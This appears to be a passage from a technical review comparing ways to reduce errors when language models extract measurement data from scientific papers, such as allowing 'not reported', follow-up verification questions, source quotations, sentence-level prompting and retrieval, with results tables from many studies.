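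## Asking the model to decline, recheck and cite its source

The sentence about films gives no measurement temperature, but the faulty output included one of 300 K. Some remedies for such errors need only a different prompt or a few more questions. The user can let the model answer "not reported", ask it to check its own answer, or require it to quote the passage each value came from.

### Permission to leave a field empty

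When a paper does not report a value, a required field prevents the model from answering correctly. For example, software that requires a numeric measurement temperature blocks the tokens for "not reported", so the model has to output a number, which may well be 300.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the answer format matters. One test used social media posts that showed how many replies they had but not what the replies said. Usman asked 13 models how people had reacted. The models had to answer in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the percentage of answers that made up a reaction:

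| Model | Prose | Option to decline | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Eight smaller open-weight models | 65–100 | 92–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose, but always did when a field required one. Adding an option to decline solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did little for Sonnet or the small open-weight models. Haiku invented no reactions for required fields, because it ignored the format all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not answer. This avoids a false record, but a program that requires JSON would fail.

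Telling a model not to guess is less effective than making a field optional. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut invented reactions from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose, but it made no difference to four of the six models tested when fields were required.

The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. Usman's second test used support tickets from untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 always chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A numeric field, like a fixed list, has no room for such a comment, so a template for measurements should allow every value to be empty.

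These inputs are unlike scientific papers, and the results differed even between the two tests. Sonnet made up reactions to 90% of the posts but never made up a customer's mood. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would invent a film's thickness.

The same kind of error occurs with papers. In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, Bhandari Sharma (2026) used a small model to collect computer simulation settings from physics papers. When the format required a number that the paper did not state, the model sometimes entered 0.0 or 1.0, which are easier to notice than a plausible value such as 300 K.

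A model can also decline too often. An expert labelled 201 settings in 25 of these papers as reported or not. The model marked 116 of them as reported and was wrong about only five. It marked the other 85 as not reported, but about 54 of those were in the paper. Some of these errors arose because the graphics card had too little memory for the model, which sometimes made it return an empty record for a whole paper. On a card with more memory, more than half of the "not reported" answers were still wrong. A blank from a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a paper omits a setting.

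*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured records, distinguishes a field that the model explicitly left empty from one missing from the output. A database could keep the same distinction and rerun the extraction for the missing fields.

### The steps of ChatExtract

Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, combined permission to decline with repeated questions in a method called ChatExtract. It collects one property at a time, as a set of triplets that each consist of a material, a value and a unit. For band gaps, it would process the films paper as follows:

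1. Ask of every sentence whether it contains a value and unit for the band gap. Only about one sentence in a hundred does, even in papers chosen by keyword.
2. Add the paper's title and the preceding sentence to each sentence that passes, since the material's name is often there.
3. Ask whether the passage gives one value or several. The films sentence gives two band gaps.
4. If there is one value, ask separately for the value, the unit and the material, and allow the model to answer that the text does not give it. If there are several, ask for a table of triplets.
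5. For a table, ask about each entry in turn, suggest that it may be wrong, and accept only "yes" or "no". One question might be whether 3.4 eV is really the band gap of the annealed films.

A "no" at the last step removes the data. Polak and Morgan ask no such follow-up questions about single values, which models rarely get wrong. They ask all the questions in one conversation but repeat the passage in each prompt, because they found that the model otherwise missed more details as the conversation grew.

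Suggesting a mistake is meant to make "no" an acceptable answer. Without the suggestion, a model may confirm what it has already written.

### What the follow-up questions remove

Polak and Morgan's main test was on bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists uniform compression. It is hard to extract because the same papers often report pressures and other kinds of stiffness in the same units. The test set had 100 sentences containing a total of 179 triplets, and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus.

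They also applied the method to 684 papers on metallic glasses to collect critical cooling rates. This is the slowest rate at which a molten alloy can cool and still become a glass instead of a crystal. The results were:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, GPT-4 | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Bulk modulus, GPT-4 without follow-ups | 42.7% | 98.9% |
| Bulk modulus, GPT-3.5 | 70.1% | 65.4% |
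| Bulk modulus, GPT-3.5 without follow-ups | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| Bulk modulus, Llama 2 70B | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| Bulk modulus in tables, GPT-4, no follow-ups used | 91% | 89% |
| Cooling rates, every mention | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Cooling rates, exact compositions and single values only | 91.9% | 84.2% |

(The introduction of the paper gives slightly lower figures for the last row, 91.6% and 83.6%.)

The follow-up questions reduced the number of wrong triplets GPT-4 returned by 93%, from about 238 to about 16. They also reduced the number of correct triplets by 11%, from about 177 to about 157. These counts are estimated from precision and recall. For a database, removing that many errors is well worth losing some correct triplets.

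Nearly all the wrong triplets came from sentences that gave no bulk modulus. Polak and Morgan call these triplets hallucinated data. But the sentences all contained numbers, so many of the triplets may have contained real values of some other property, which would make them misattributions.

The test provides much less evidence about errors like the films swap. On sentences that did report bulk moduli, GPT-4 returned only about one wrong triplet even without follow-up questions, so the questions had almost no errors to remove. The weaker GPT-3.5 made a few more mistakes. On sentences with several values, the questions removed about four of its six wrong triplets, but also 23 of its 94 correct ones.

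Follow-up questions also seem to miss small changes of meaning. Typical errors in the extracted cooling rates were "0.1" where the paper had "<0.1", or a single number where it had a range. A model asked whether 0.1 is in the text can truthfully answer yes. The much better score in the last row of the table comes from leaving out ranges, limits and vaguely named materials, which cut the reference data from 721 entries to 313.

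These results are for models from early 2023. A current model would probably return far fewer wrong triplets at the first attempt, leaving fewer for the follow-up questions to remove.

### An independent test on band gaps

In December 2025, Ning and colleagues published results for ChatExtract on their 200 randomly chosen papers, and they were far worse:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
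| ChatExtract with Qwen2.5 14B | 43% | 20% | 27% |
| ChatExtract with Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 11% | 18% |
| ChatExtract with Llama 2 13B | 7% | 13% | 9% |
| LangChain, best version | 45% | 15% | 23% |
| Kimi | 27% | 19% | 22% |
| ChemDataExtractor | 43% | 9% | 15% |
| BERT-PSIE | 39% | 10% | 15% |

LangChain and Kimi retrieve the parts of a paper that seem relevant and then pass them to a language model. BERT-PSIE is a tagger. ChatExtract had the highest F1, but the margins of error are too wide to say that it beat LangChain or Kimi.

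Ning and colleagues used different prompts from the original bulk modulus test, and small open-weight models instead of GPT-4. They also counted every band gap in a paper's text and tables, whereas the original test counted only values in a set of selected sentences. Of their 220 band gaps, 82 were in tables, which their version of ChatExtract did not read, and 70 needed information from more than one sentence.

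The position of the data does not fully explain these results. Even when a paper gave one material and one band gap in a single sentence, no tool correctly extracted more than a quarter of the values. When a tool failed, it had usually extracted something from the sentence but recorded the wrong material or value, or left out a necessary detail. Follow-up questions are evidently not enough to make a weak model reliable.

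With Qwen2.5, ChatExtract returned data from only 5 of 163 papers without band gaps. Its follow-up questions may have filtered out irrelevant numbers, but they may explain little of this result, because ChemDataExtractor asks no follow-up questions and returned nothing from any of these papers.

### Source tracking

In source tracking, the model has to return each value with the passage that supports it. For 3.2 eV, it would return the sentence about the films. A reader can then check the value against the passage, and the passage can also help the model if the extraction has several stages.

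Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, on 100 articles about alloys. The articles covered 396 materials, with 47 fields for each. One version of their system extracted everything in a single pass. Another worked in four stages:

1. Find all the materials, with their compositions and processing.
2. Extract the microstructure of one material.
3. Extract the mechanical properties of the same material, then return to stage 2 for the next one.
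4. Check the complete set of records against the article.

A third version used the same stages but recorded a source passage for every value and passed it on to the later stages. The scores were:

| | Single pass | Four stages | Four stages with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, precision | 0.914 | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| All fields, recall | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.940 |
| Microstructure, precision | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.934 |
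| Microstructure, recall | 0.828 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Properties, precision | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| Properties, recall | 0.896 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Materials missed | 37 | 43 | 13 |

In the first two rows, all 47 fields count as wrong for any material that the system missed or made up. The microstructure and property rows cover only correctly identified materials.

Splitting the task into stages lowered overall recall slightly, because the system missed more materials. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the final check. Without the source passages, the model could not tell what a phrase like "the FSA specimen" referred to, so it merged or deleted some materials. A recheck can therefore remove correct data as well as errors. With the passages attached, the system missed only 13 materials and returned none of the 12 non-existent ones from the single pass.

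For the mechanical properties, recall did rise while precision fell, from 0.978 to 0.941 in the paper's table. The text gives the two precision figures in the wrong order but also calls the change a decrease. If these averages applied to 1,000 reported values, the single pass would return 896 correct values and about 20 wrong ones, while the source-tracked version would return 991 correct and about 62 wrong. The extra correct values are worth the extra errors if someone reviews the records, but less clearly so if nobody does.

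The largest changes were for tests done away from room temperature. For strength tests of this kind, recall for the test temperature rose from 0.569 to 1.000, while precision fell from 0.967 to 0.895.

Wang and colleagues claim "zero false positives" for the source-tracked version, but this is true only of whole materials. It still returned wrong values, and they sorted its 40 errors on properties into three groups:

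| Error | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion, mostly between materials | 62.5% | 25 |
| Omission | 25% | 10 |
| Unwarranted inference | 12.5% | 5 |

Most of the confusions were misattributions. One article reported that an alloy's hardness rose from 330 to 380 during ageing, and the model gave the starting value to a sample that had already aged. The source passage was correct and contained the number, but the model had misread it. In another case, the model recorded a yield strength "approaching 1.0 GPa" as exactly 1.0 GPa.

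The inferences were calculations that the paper did not justify. For example, one article gave an alloy's base strength as 165 MPa and the contribution of small particles as 244.3 MPa. The model added them and recorded 409 MPa as a measured value. In some omissions, the model made the opposite mistake and did not work out a value that the paper described only by comparison with another sample.

Wang and colleagues did not test a single pass with source passages, so their comparison does not show how much the passages would help without the stages. They also used model output to correct their gold annotation, which may have favoured the model's readings, as with LitXBench.

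A program can at least confirm that a quoted passage exists. Bhandari Sharma ran this check on the simulation settings and also required each number to appear somewhere in the paper. The second check removed 51 numbers, about a sixth of those it could test. Some were well-known constants for other materials, which apparently came from the model's training data. But in 30 cases the model marked a setting as reported and quoted as evidence a sentence stating that it was not. The system also assigned a dimension of a silicon sulfide crystal to pure silicon, even though the supporting quotation was genuine.

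Asking for sources may also make extraction less accurate. Ning and colleagues warn of this for LangChain and Kimi, because the models they tested did worse when given several tasks at once. Wang and colleagues found no such loss overall, perhaps because their model, o3-mini, is stronger and extracted fewer fields at each stage.

### Checking a finished table

The results are much less encouraging when a model has to check a whole table of finished records. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 2 of the 39 planted errors. It approved swapped rows and columns, citing page numbers for them, and confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates, which can be checked without interpretation.

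Before planting the errors, the researchers asked the model for comments on the original table. They considered 12 of its 53 suggestions potentially useful. Most of the rest repeated what was already in the table, and four gave text that did not come from the source under review.

In the planted-errors study, the model had to compare many columns with five documents at once and could comment on whatever it chose. A ChatExtract follow-up asks for one "yes" or "no" about one entry and includes the relevant passage in the prompt. It also suggests that the entry may be wrong, whereas the planted-errors prompt presented the table as the user's own work.

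The false page numbers also show that a citation is weak evidence if the model produces it to support an answer it has already accepted. A page number is particularly weak because a reader has to search the page to check it, which takes longer than checking a quoted sentence.

Better prompts help models find more errors, but not enough to make them reliable. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 known errors in manuscripts. A prompt that asked them to verify the content raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

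Asking a model to reflect on its own extraction has also brought only small gains. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which used 36 medical studies, reflection raised the share of error-free background items from 81.6% to 85.0% for ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gained about one percentage point. All three gains were within the margin of error.

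The gain was larger in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), which did not use scientific papers. A grading model checked the extracted values against the document and could correct them. Its answers matched the reference data 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the original extraction, and 76.6% compared with 61.1% on difficult cases. Choosing between candidate values may be easier than finding them, but roughly a fifth of the grading model's answers were still wrong.

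### When a recheck is independent evidence

A second reading is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from those in the first. Suppose two readings of 100 records each get 10 wrong. If the errors are independent, about one record will be wrong in both readings, and the two will disagree on about 18. A person who settles the disagreements will correct nearly all the errors. But if the second reading repeats the first exactly, the two will agree on all 100 records and the check will catch none of the 10 errors.

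Repeating the same prompt can come close to that second case. When Bhandari Sharma ran the small model three times at temperature zero on a graphics card with enough memory for it, the three outputs were identical. On the smaller card the outputs differed, and combining them recovered 35 settings that the best single run had missed. Combining runs helps against omissions but cannot correct a misattribution.

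Asking follow-up questions in a new conversation hides the earlier answer from the model, which should make it less likely to repeat a mistake. But when Polak and Morgan tried this with GPT-3.5, precision stayed at 70% and recall fell from 65% to 55%. They had written the questions for a continuous conversation, so the test may understate how well the method can work. A question that states the whole claim, such as whether the annealed films had a band gap of 3.4 eV, would not depend on earlier messages.

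Another part of the paper can provide better evidence than a second look at the same sentence. In *Automated Extraction of Material Properties Using LLM-Based AI Agents*, Ghosh and Tewari (2025) extracted data on thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, separately from the text and the tables, and their system then compared the two. If the films paper also listed its band gaps in a table, a swap in the values extracted from the text would show up as a conflict. Ghosh and Tewari generally prefer the value from the text because its context is clearer. Here that would keep the error, so it would be safer to have a person check the conflict. This method cannot help with the many values that appear only once in a paper.

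### A second model or a person

A different model is less likely to repeat the same misreading, but it may have the same weaknesses. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numerical contradictions when it had only the text, and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. Using Pixtral-Large to check Qwen2.5-VL would help with such errors. Neither model found any of the errors that reversed a trend, and swapping the two band gaps also reverses a trend.

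It is difficult to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or simply because it is more capable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tried to measure this using planted errors and three reviewer models from two developers. But it had only one model at each level of ability, so it could not separate the two explanations. A single model also produced all the material under review. A cleaner test would have several equally capable models review both their own work and each other's.

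For extraction, a second model is probably most useful if it reads the paper without seeing the first model's answer. In the study of spall strength, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed on about one in nine of the values from text and tables, and about half of those from figures. A person would need to settle only these disagreements and spot-check some of the records on which the models agree, in case both misread a sentence in the same way.

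A model can also work alongside a human extractor. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of items in systematic reviews and made errors on 5.2%. Having a person and a model extract the data separately is more promising than asking the model to approve the person's table, because comparing their results reveals disagreements even if neither noticed a mistake.

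People also miss errors when they check data, as the errors that models found in LitXBench show. A reviewer who sees only a plausible number may accept it, just as a model does. Showing the reviewer the record next to its source passage makes the check faster. For the films, the reviewer would need to read only one sentence to see that the two band gaps were swapped.

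## Reasoning one sentence at a time

Sentence-based prompting is meant to prevent misattributions, instead of catching them afterwards through rechecking. The model first finds the sentence that contains a quantity and then reasons within that sentence, so it is less likely to choose a noun from several sentences away as the entity. Huang and colleagues recommend this over rule-based prompting, in which the model applies the full annotation rules to the whole passage.

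### How the two methods proceed

Suppose the films sentence followed another invented sentence in the same paragraph:

> We dried the glass substrates at 120 °C. Films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h had a band gap of 3.2 eV, against 3.4 eV for untreated films.

With sentence-based prompting, the model deals with one quantity at a time. For 450 °C it would:

1. Find the sentence that contains 450 °C and copy it out.
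2. Name the unit and any modifier.
3. Choose the entity and its property from the words of that sentence.
4. Move on to the next quantity.

With rule-based prompting, the model deals with one type of component at a time:

1. List every quantity in the passage, from 120 °C to 3.4 eV.
2. Go through the list and assign units and modifiers.
3. Go through it again for properties, entities and qualifiers.
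4. Assemble the records.

The rule-based model can pick either "glass substrates" or "films" as the entity for 450 °C. The sentence-based model should consider only the films. Neither method specifically prevents the swapped band gaps, because both values and both kinds of film are in the same sentence.

The restriction to one sentence is also only an instruction in the prompt. The model still receives the whole passage and could draw on any of it, whereas ChatExtract leaves most of the text out.

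Once a model has found the right sentence, it still has to identify what each number refers to. *Measurement Context Extraction from Text* (2017) describes an early system that used grammar to do this. It gives the example of a sentence about climate, in which a drop in water vapour slowed the rate of increase in surface temperature in the following decade by 25%. The 25% describes the rate of increase, but the nearest noun is "decade".

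### Results for six untrained models

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on six general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, without training them for the task. The table gives the overall overlap F1 on MeasEval and on MeasEval-Ext, their test set of newer passages with unfamiliar units:

| Model | MeasEval, rule-based | MeasEval, sentence-based | Ext, rule-based | Ext, sentence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
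| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.359 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.462 |
| GPT-5 | 0.371 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.271 | 0.320 | 0.312 | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.286 | 0.212 | 0.296 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.181 | 0.033 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, both Qwen models scored lower with sentence-based prompting than with rule-based prompting on both datasets, and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly lower on MeasEval-Ext. This contradicts their claim that sentence-based prompting "consistently outperforms rule-based prompting" across all these models. The DeepSeek-V3 drop of 0.013 may be chance, since its sentence-based score had a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs, but the Qwen drops are too large for chance to explain.

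The smaller Qwen model failed at the first step, finding quantities. Its score for this step fell from 0.491 to 0.151 on MeasEval and from 0.501 to 0.065 on MeasEval-Ext. A model that misses a quantity also loses credit for its unit, entity and property. Huang and colleagues do not explain the drop. The model may have been unable to follow the procedure, since a version they trained to answer this way did far better.

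Reasoning one sentence at a time moderately improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model. Its scores rose by about 0.08 on both datasets, several times the variation between runs, but stayed well below 0.5.

### Which errors the method reduces

The overall scores hide changes in opposite directions. These are the component scores on MeasEval for the two strongest models:

| Component | GPT-5, rule-based | GPT-5, sentence-based | Gemini, rule-based | Gemini, sentence-based |
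|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.804 | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.782 |
| Unit | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.882 |
| Modifier | 0.395 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.486 |
| Measured entity | 0.361 | 0.397 | 0.306 | 0.436 |
| HasQuantity | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.266 | 0.376 |
| Measured property | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.287 | 0.386 |
| HasProperty | 0.020 | 0.226 | 0.090 | 0.280 |
| Qualifier | 0.152 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.143 |
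| Qualifies | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.056 |

The largest gain for both models was on HasProperty, the relation between an entity and its property. This score rose for all six models on both datasets. The quantity score rose only for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 and fell for the other four models on both datasets.

Sentence-based prompting therefore seems to reduce linking errors, which include many misattributions, but there is little sign that it reduces fabrication. Huang and colleagues do not give precision and recall for this comparison, so a lower quantity score could mean more invented values, more missed values or worse span boundaries. Missed measurements are probably not the main cause of GPT-5's lower quantity score, because they would also have lowered its unit score, which rose. GPT-5 may have missed counts, which have no unit, or copied too many or too few words.

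Some of the gain on HasProperty may come from the form of the answer rather than from reading one sentence at a time. With rule-based prompting, GPT-5 identified properties as well as with sentence-based prompting, and entities nearly as well, but its HasProperty score was almost zero. A model that often finds both the entity and the property should link them correctly more often than that by chance. It may have written the links in the wrong form, for example by connecting both directly to the quantity. The sentence-based answers that Huang and colleagues print use a fixed wording that names the entity a quantity describes and then the property of that entity, which leaves much less room for this mistake.

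Distinguishing between the two explanations would require using the same fixed wording with both methods. The methods currently differ in how much text the model processes, the order of its steps and the form of its answer.

Sentence-based answers were also 27% shorter on MeasEval, averaging 871 tokens against 1,193 for rule-based answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to less reasoning across the whole passage. Only the output is shorter, since the model has to read the passage either way. The difference may also be smaller on long documents, because the model has to locate the context for each quantity separately, a requirement that Huang and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

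### When the answer is outside the sentence

The films paper might give the annealing temperature, 450 °C, in its methods section and later state only that "the annealed films had a band gap of 3.2 eV". A model that uses only that sentence will return the right band gap for the right films but omit the annealing temperature.

It could also return the wrong entity. If the sentence read "Its band gap was 3.2 eV on a glass substrate", the material would be named in an earlier sentence and only the substrate in this one. A model that has to fill the entity field might well enter the substrate. In the Rhea example, the model chose the nearest noun phrase even though the right entity was in the same sentence.

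About a third of the values in the band gap test on 200 papers needed information from more than one sentence. MeasEval also includes relations that cross sentences. Harper and colleagues tried a baseline that linked each property to the nearest quantity, and each entity to the nearest property or quantity. It scored 0.075 on HasQuantity and 0.007 on HasProperty, but these scores are weak evidence against linking by distance because the baseline seldom found the right entities and properties to link.

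Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-based extraction often struggles with long-range links and tends to miss rare components such as qualifiers. Their results are consistent with this. On MeasEval-Ext, the qualifier score fell for all six models, for example from 0.140 to 0.100 for Gemini. On MeasEval it fell for five of the six, although the changes for GPT-5 and Gemini were within the variation between runs. The score for the Qualifies relation rose for five models on MeasEval-Ext, but it never reached 0.08, so it is weak evidence of how well any of them linked conditions to values.

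This is a serious problem for a database of measurements, and MeasEval probably understates it. According to *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 8* (2021), which describes one of the competing systems, only about 4% of the MeasEval texts are longer than 512 tokens. The benchmark can show whether reading a sentence works better than reading a paragraph, but not what a model misses when a condition is stated five pages away.

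### Tests on longer texts

Studies of whole papers have compared larger amounts of text. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, used 2,257 articles from the social and behavioural sciences, with an average length of about 18,000 tokens. They gave four models a finding from each abstract and asked for the matching hypothesis in the body of the article, then for the statistical result that tested it. The models received either the whole article or a few paragraphs that a retrieval program had selected. The table shows the average F1 over the four models:

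| Text supplied | Hypothesis | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 paragraphs, best selection method | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The best selection method used a retriever trained for this task, followed by a language model that picked five paragraphs from 30 candidates.

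Selecting paragraphs clearly helped with hypotheses. An article usually contains many paragraphs on the same topic as its main hypothesis, so removing most of them leaves the model fewer wrong statements to choose from. For statistical results, which are closer to measurements, the model did worse with five paragraphs from the basic retriever than with the whole article, because the retriever often left out the paragraph containing the result.

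The average also doesn't show how the models differed. On statistical results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.35 with the whole article and 0.30 with the best selection of paragraphs, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.18 to 0.35. A model that handles long texts well may therefore lose more from a bad selection than it gains from a shorter prompt.

A model can have the right paragraph and still extract the wrong result from it. Even with the correct paragraph, the models scored only about 0.5 on statistical results. Koneru and colleagues had removed tables and figures, which may explain part of the shortfall. But their scoring is also lenient, because it checks the type of statistical test and not the value of the test statistic. In one example, a model returned a result about complex mental states instead of basic ones, with different means and a different test statistic. It still got full credit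 for the type of test and the sample size, and partial credit for the variables.

A coarser comparison gives some support to the idea that unrelated text supplies wrong partners. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, returned to the 52 papers from the earlier study of meta-analysis data. They tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and four open-weight models. (They put the average paper at 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the much lower figure in the earlier study was probably a mistake.) The average F1 scores, in percent, were:

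| What the model had to return | About ten papers together | One paper at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts about the study, such as its country | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Single items of the analysis, such as a variable | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| Linked items, such as a variable with its unit or a pair with its method | 38.1 | 48.3 |

Reading one paper at a time helped most with records that required the model to link several items. All five models improved on these records, GPT-5.4 from 44.7 to 51.9 and the smallest Qwen model from 20.3 to 42.6. Some of this gain was almost automatic, because a record counted as correct only if the model assigned it to the right paper, which is easy when the prompt contains only one paper.

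The loss on single facts is less convincing. Most of it came from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, whose scores on these questions varied widely between runs. Without that model, the average falls by about 2 points instead of nearly 7.

Shorter input can also change the kind of error a model makes. When Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, compiled lists of variables and results from one paper at a time, its recall rose from 49.6% to 71.2% and its precision fell from 69.7% to 65.6%. It missed far fewer items, but a slightly larger share of those it returned were wrong. For GPT-5.4, both measures improved.

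Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Two small models could still repeat the evidence almost as well as before, but they became much worse at using it to solve the problem. In *MedicalBench* (2026), which tested extraction from clinical notes, the length of a note had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). In *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025), which used technical documents about particle accelerators, adding the neighbouring paragraphs to each retrieved one made answers slightly less accurate. *Extracting Problem and Method Sentence from Scientific Papers* (2026) found almost no difference between sentence-level and paragraph-level prompts, but the models did too badly with both for the comparison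 to be informative.

For measurements, the best amount of text probably depends on the field being extracted. The sentence reporting a measurement usually contains the value and unit, and extra text mostly adds other numbers to confuse with them. The sample's identity and the measurement conditions are more often elsewhere, and Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues warn that key information in chemistry papers can be anywhere in the document. A sensible procedure would take the value from its sentence, then search the rest of the paper only for details missing from that sentence, such as how the researchers annealed the films. None of these studies tests that procedure directly, although the staged system for alloy papers comes close, since it identified every material before extracting their properties.

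## Supplying structured information from outside the model

Under all of these prompting methods, the language model still has to find everything itself. Other software can do part of the work. One program might list the quantities in a passage before the model reads it, and another might search the paper for the passages that matter. A schema, which is a formal description of the fields in a record, can restrict what the model writes. For the films sentence, each kind of help could prevent some errors and cause others:

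| Help | Example | Error it could prevent | Error it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate values | A list of 450 °C, 2 h, 3.2 eV and 3.4 eV | Inventing 300 K or omitting 2 h | Copying a wrong value from the list |
| Retrieved passages | The films sentence and the paragraph on annealing | Choosing an entity from an unrelated part of the paper | Omitting a value because the search missed its passage |
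| Schema | The value must be a number and the unit must be eV | Writing "large" as the value, or giving a band gap in kelvin | Inventing a value for a required field |

None of these would stop a model from swapping the two band gaps, because both values would be on the list, in the retrieved passage and in the right unit.

### Candidate values from another tool

Foppiano and colleagues tried the first kind of help in 2024 with grobid-quantities, a small program that recognises quantities in scientific text. They added its list to the prompt as examples from the passage, which the model was free to ignore, and asked three OpenAI models to extract every quantity in MeasEval. The figures are averages over three runs:

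| Model | F1 without hints | F1 with hints | Correct, without → with | Wrong, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.2% | 59.2% | 235 → 959 | 319 → 616 |
| GPT-4 | 59.5% | 61.6% | 945 → 1,014 | 567 → 616 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.3% | 62.4% | 911 → 1,035 | 607 → 625 |

(The F1 scores come from the paper's appendix, and the counts follow from the precision and number of answers given there. The main text reports a gain of only about 2 points, and only for the two GPT-4 models.)

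With hints, all three models missed fewer quantities but returned more wrong ones. Foppiano and colleagues suspect that wrong or incomplete hints misled the models. The scores are consistent with this, since grobid-quantities itself scored about 59% on MeasEval and all three models ended up close to that. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have done little more than copy the hints. Confirming the suspicion would require counting how many of the wrong hints reappeared in the answers.

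Many of the wrong answers were probably not invented. Grobid-quantities scored about 85% on its own test data, and Foppiano and colleagues attribute its lower score on MeasEval to different annotation rules, such as those for approximate values. A model that copied "400 °C" from the list would be marked wrong if the gold quantity was "approximately 400 °C".

Hints helped much more with the names of superconducting materials. These hints came from a program built for papers on superconductors, and they raised F1 from 51% to 77% for GPT-4 and from 45% to 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models then scored slightly higher than the program itself. Hints seem to be about as good as the tool that produces them, at least for models of that period.

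Newer models have less to gain from a tool like grobid-quantities. GPT-5 scored 0.80 on MeasEval quantities without hints, although under a different scoring method. Such a tool may now be more useful for checking finished records, or during training, where Huang and colleagues use two similar programs.

### Passages retrieved from the paper

Retrieval supplies text instead of values. He and colleagues tested it in November 2026 with MatExtractBench, whose scoring rules count one field of one material at a time. The benchmark covers two kinds of material:

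- **Nanozymes**, which are nanomaterials that act like enzymes. The data include 952 materials, with 23 fields for each, such as size, shape, optimal pH and reaction rate.
- **Perovskite solar cells**, which use a particular class of crystal to absorb light. There are seven fields, four for electrical performance and three for the chemicals that researchers added to different layers.

The main set-up works through one paper at a time:

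1. Load the paper into RagFlow, a retrieval program, which splits it into short passages. For solar cells, load the supplementary file as well.
2. Search those passages for text about one named material and the requested fields.
3. Have the model fill in the fields from the passages found. For nanozymes, do this in three rounds, each covering a different group of fields.
4. When all the materials in the paper are done, save the records and delete the paper from the index (the collection of passages that RagFlow searches).

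He and colleagues compared this with three other set-ups. One also used retrieval but left earlier papers in the index. The other two used no retrieval. In one of those, the prompt did not name the fields, and in the other it identified the paper and the material. They ran 15 models in each set-up. Thirteen were fairly small models on their own computers, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they accessed DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen-Max online. The table gives the averages over all 15 models, in percent:

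| Set-up | Nanozymes: precision | Recall | F1 | Solar cells: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, index cleared after each paper | 54.0 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.0 | 26.9 |
| Retrieval, earlier papers kept | 18.8 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| No retrieval, fields not named | 6.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| No retrieval, paper and material named | 30.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 24.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |

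Clearing the index raised the average F1 by 14.2 points for nanozymes and 25.1 points for solar cells. All 15 models improved on solar cells. The benefit varied more on nanozymes, where Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 5.35% with or without clearing.

### How values from another paper can enter a record

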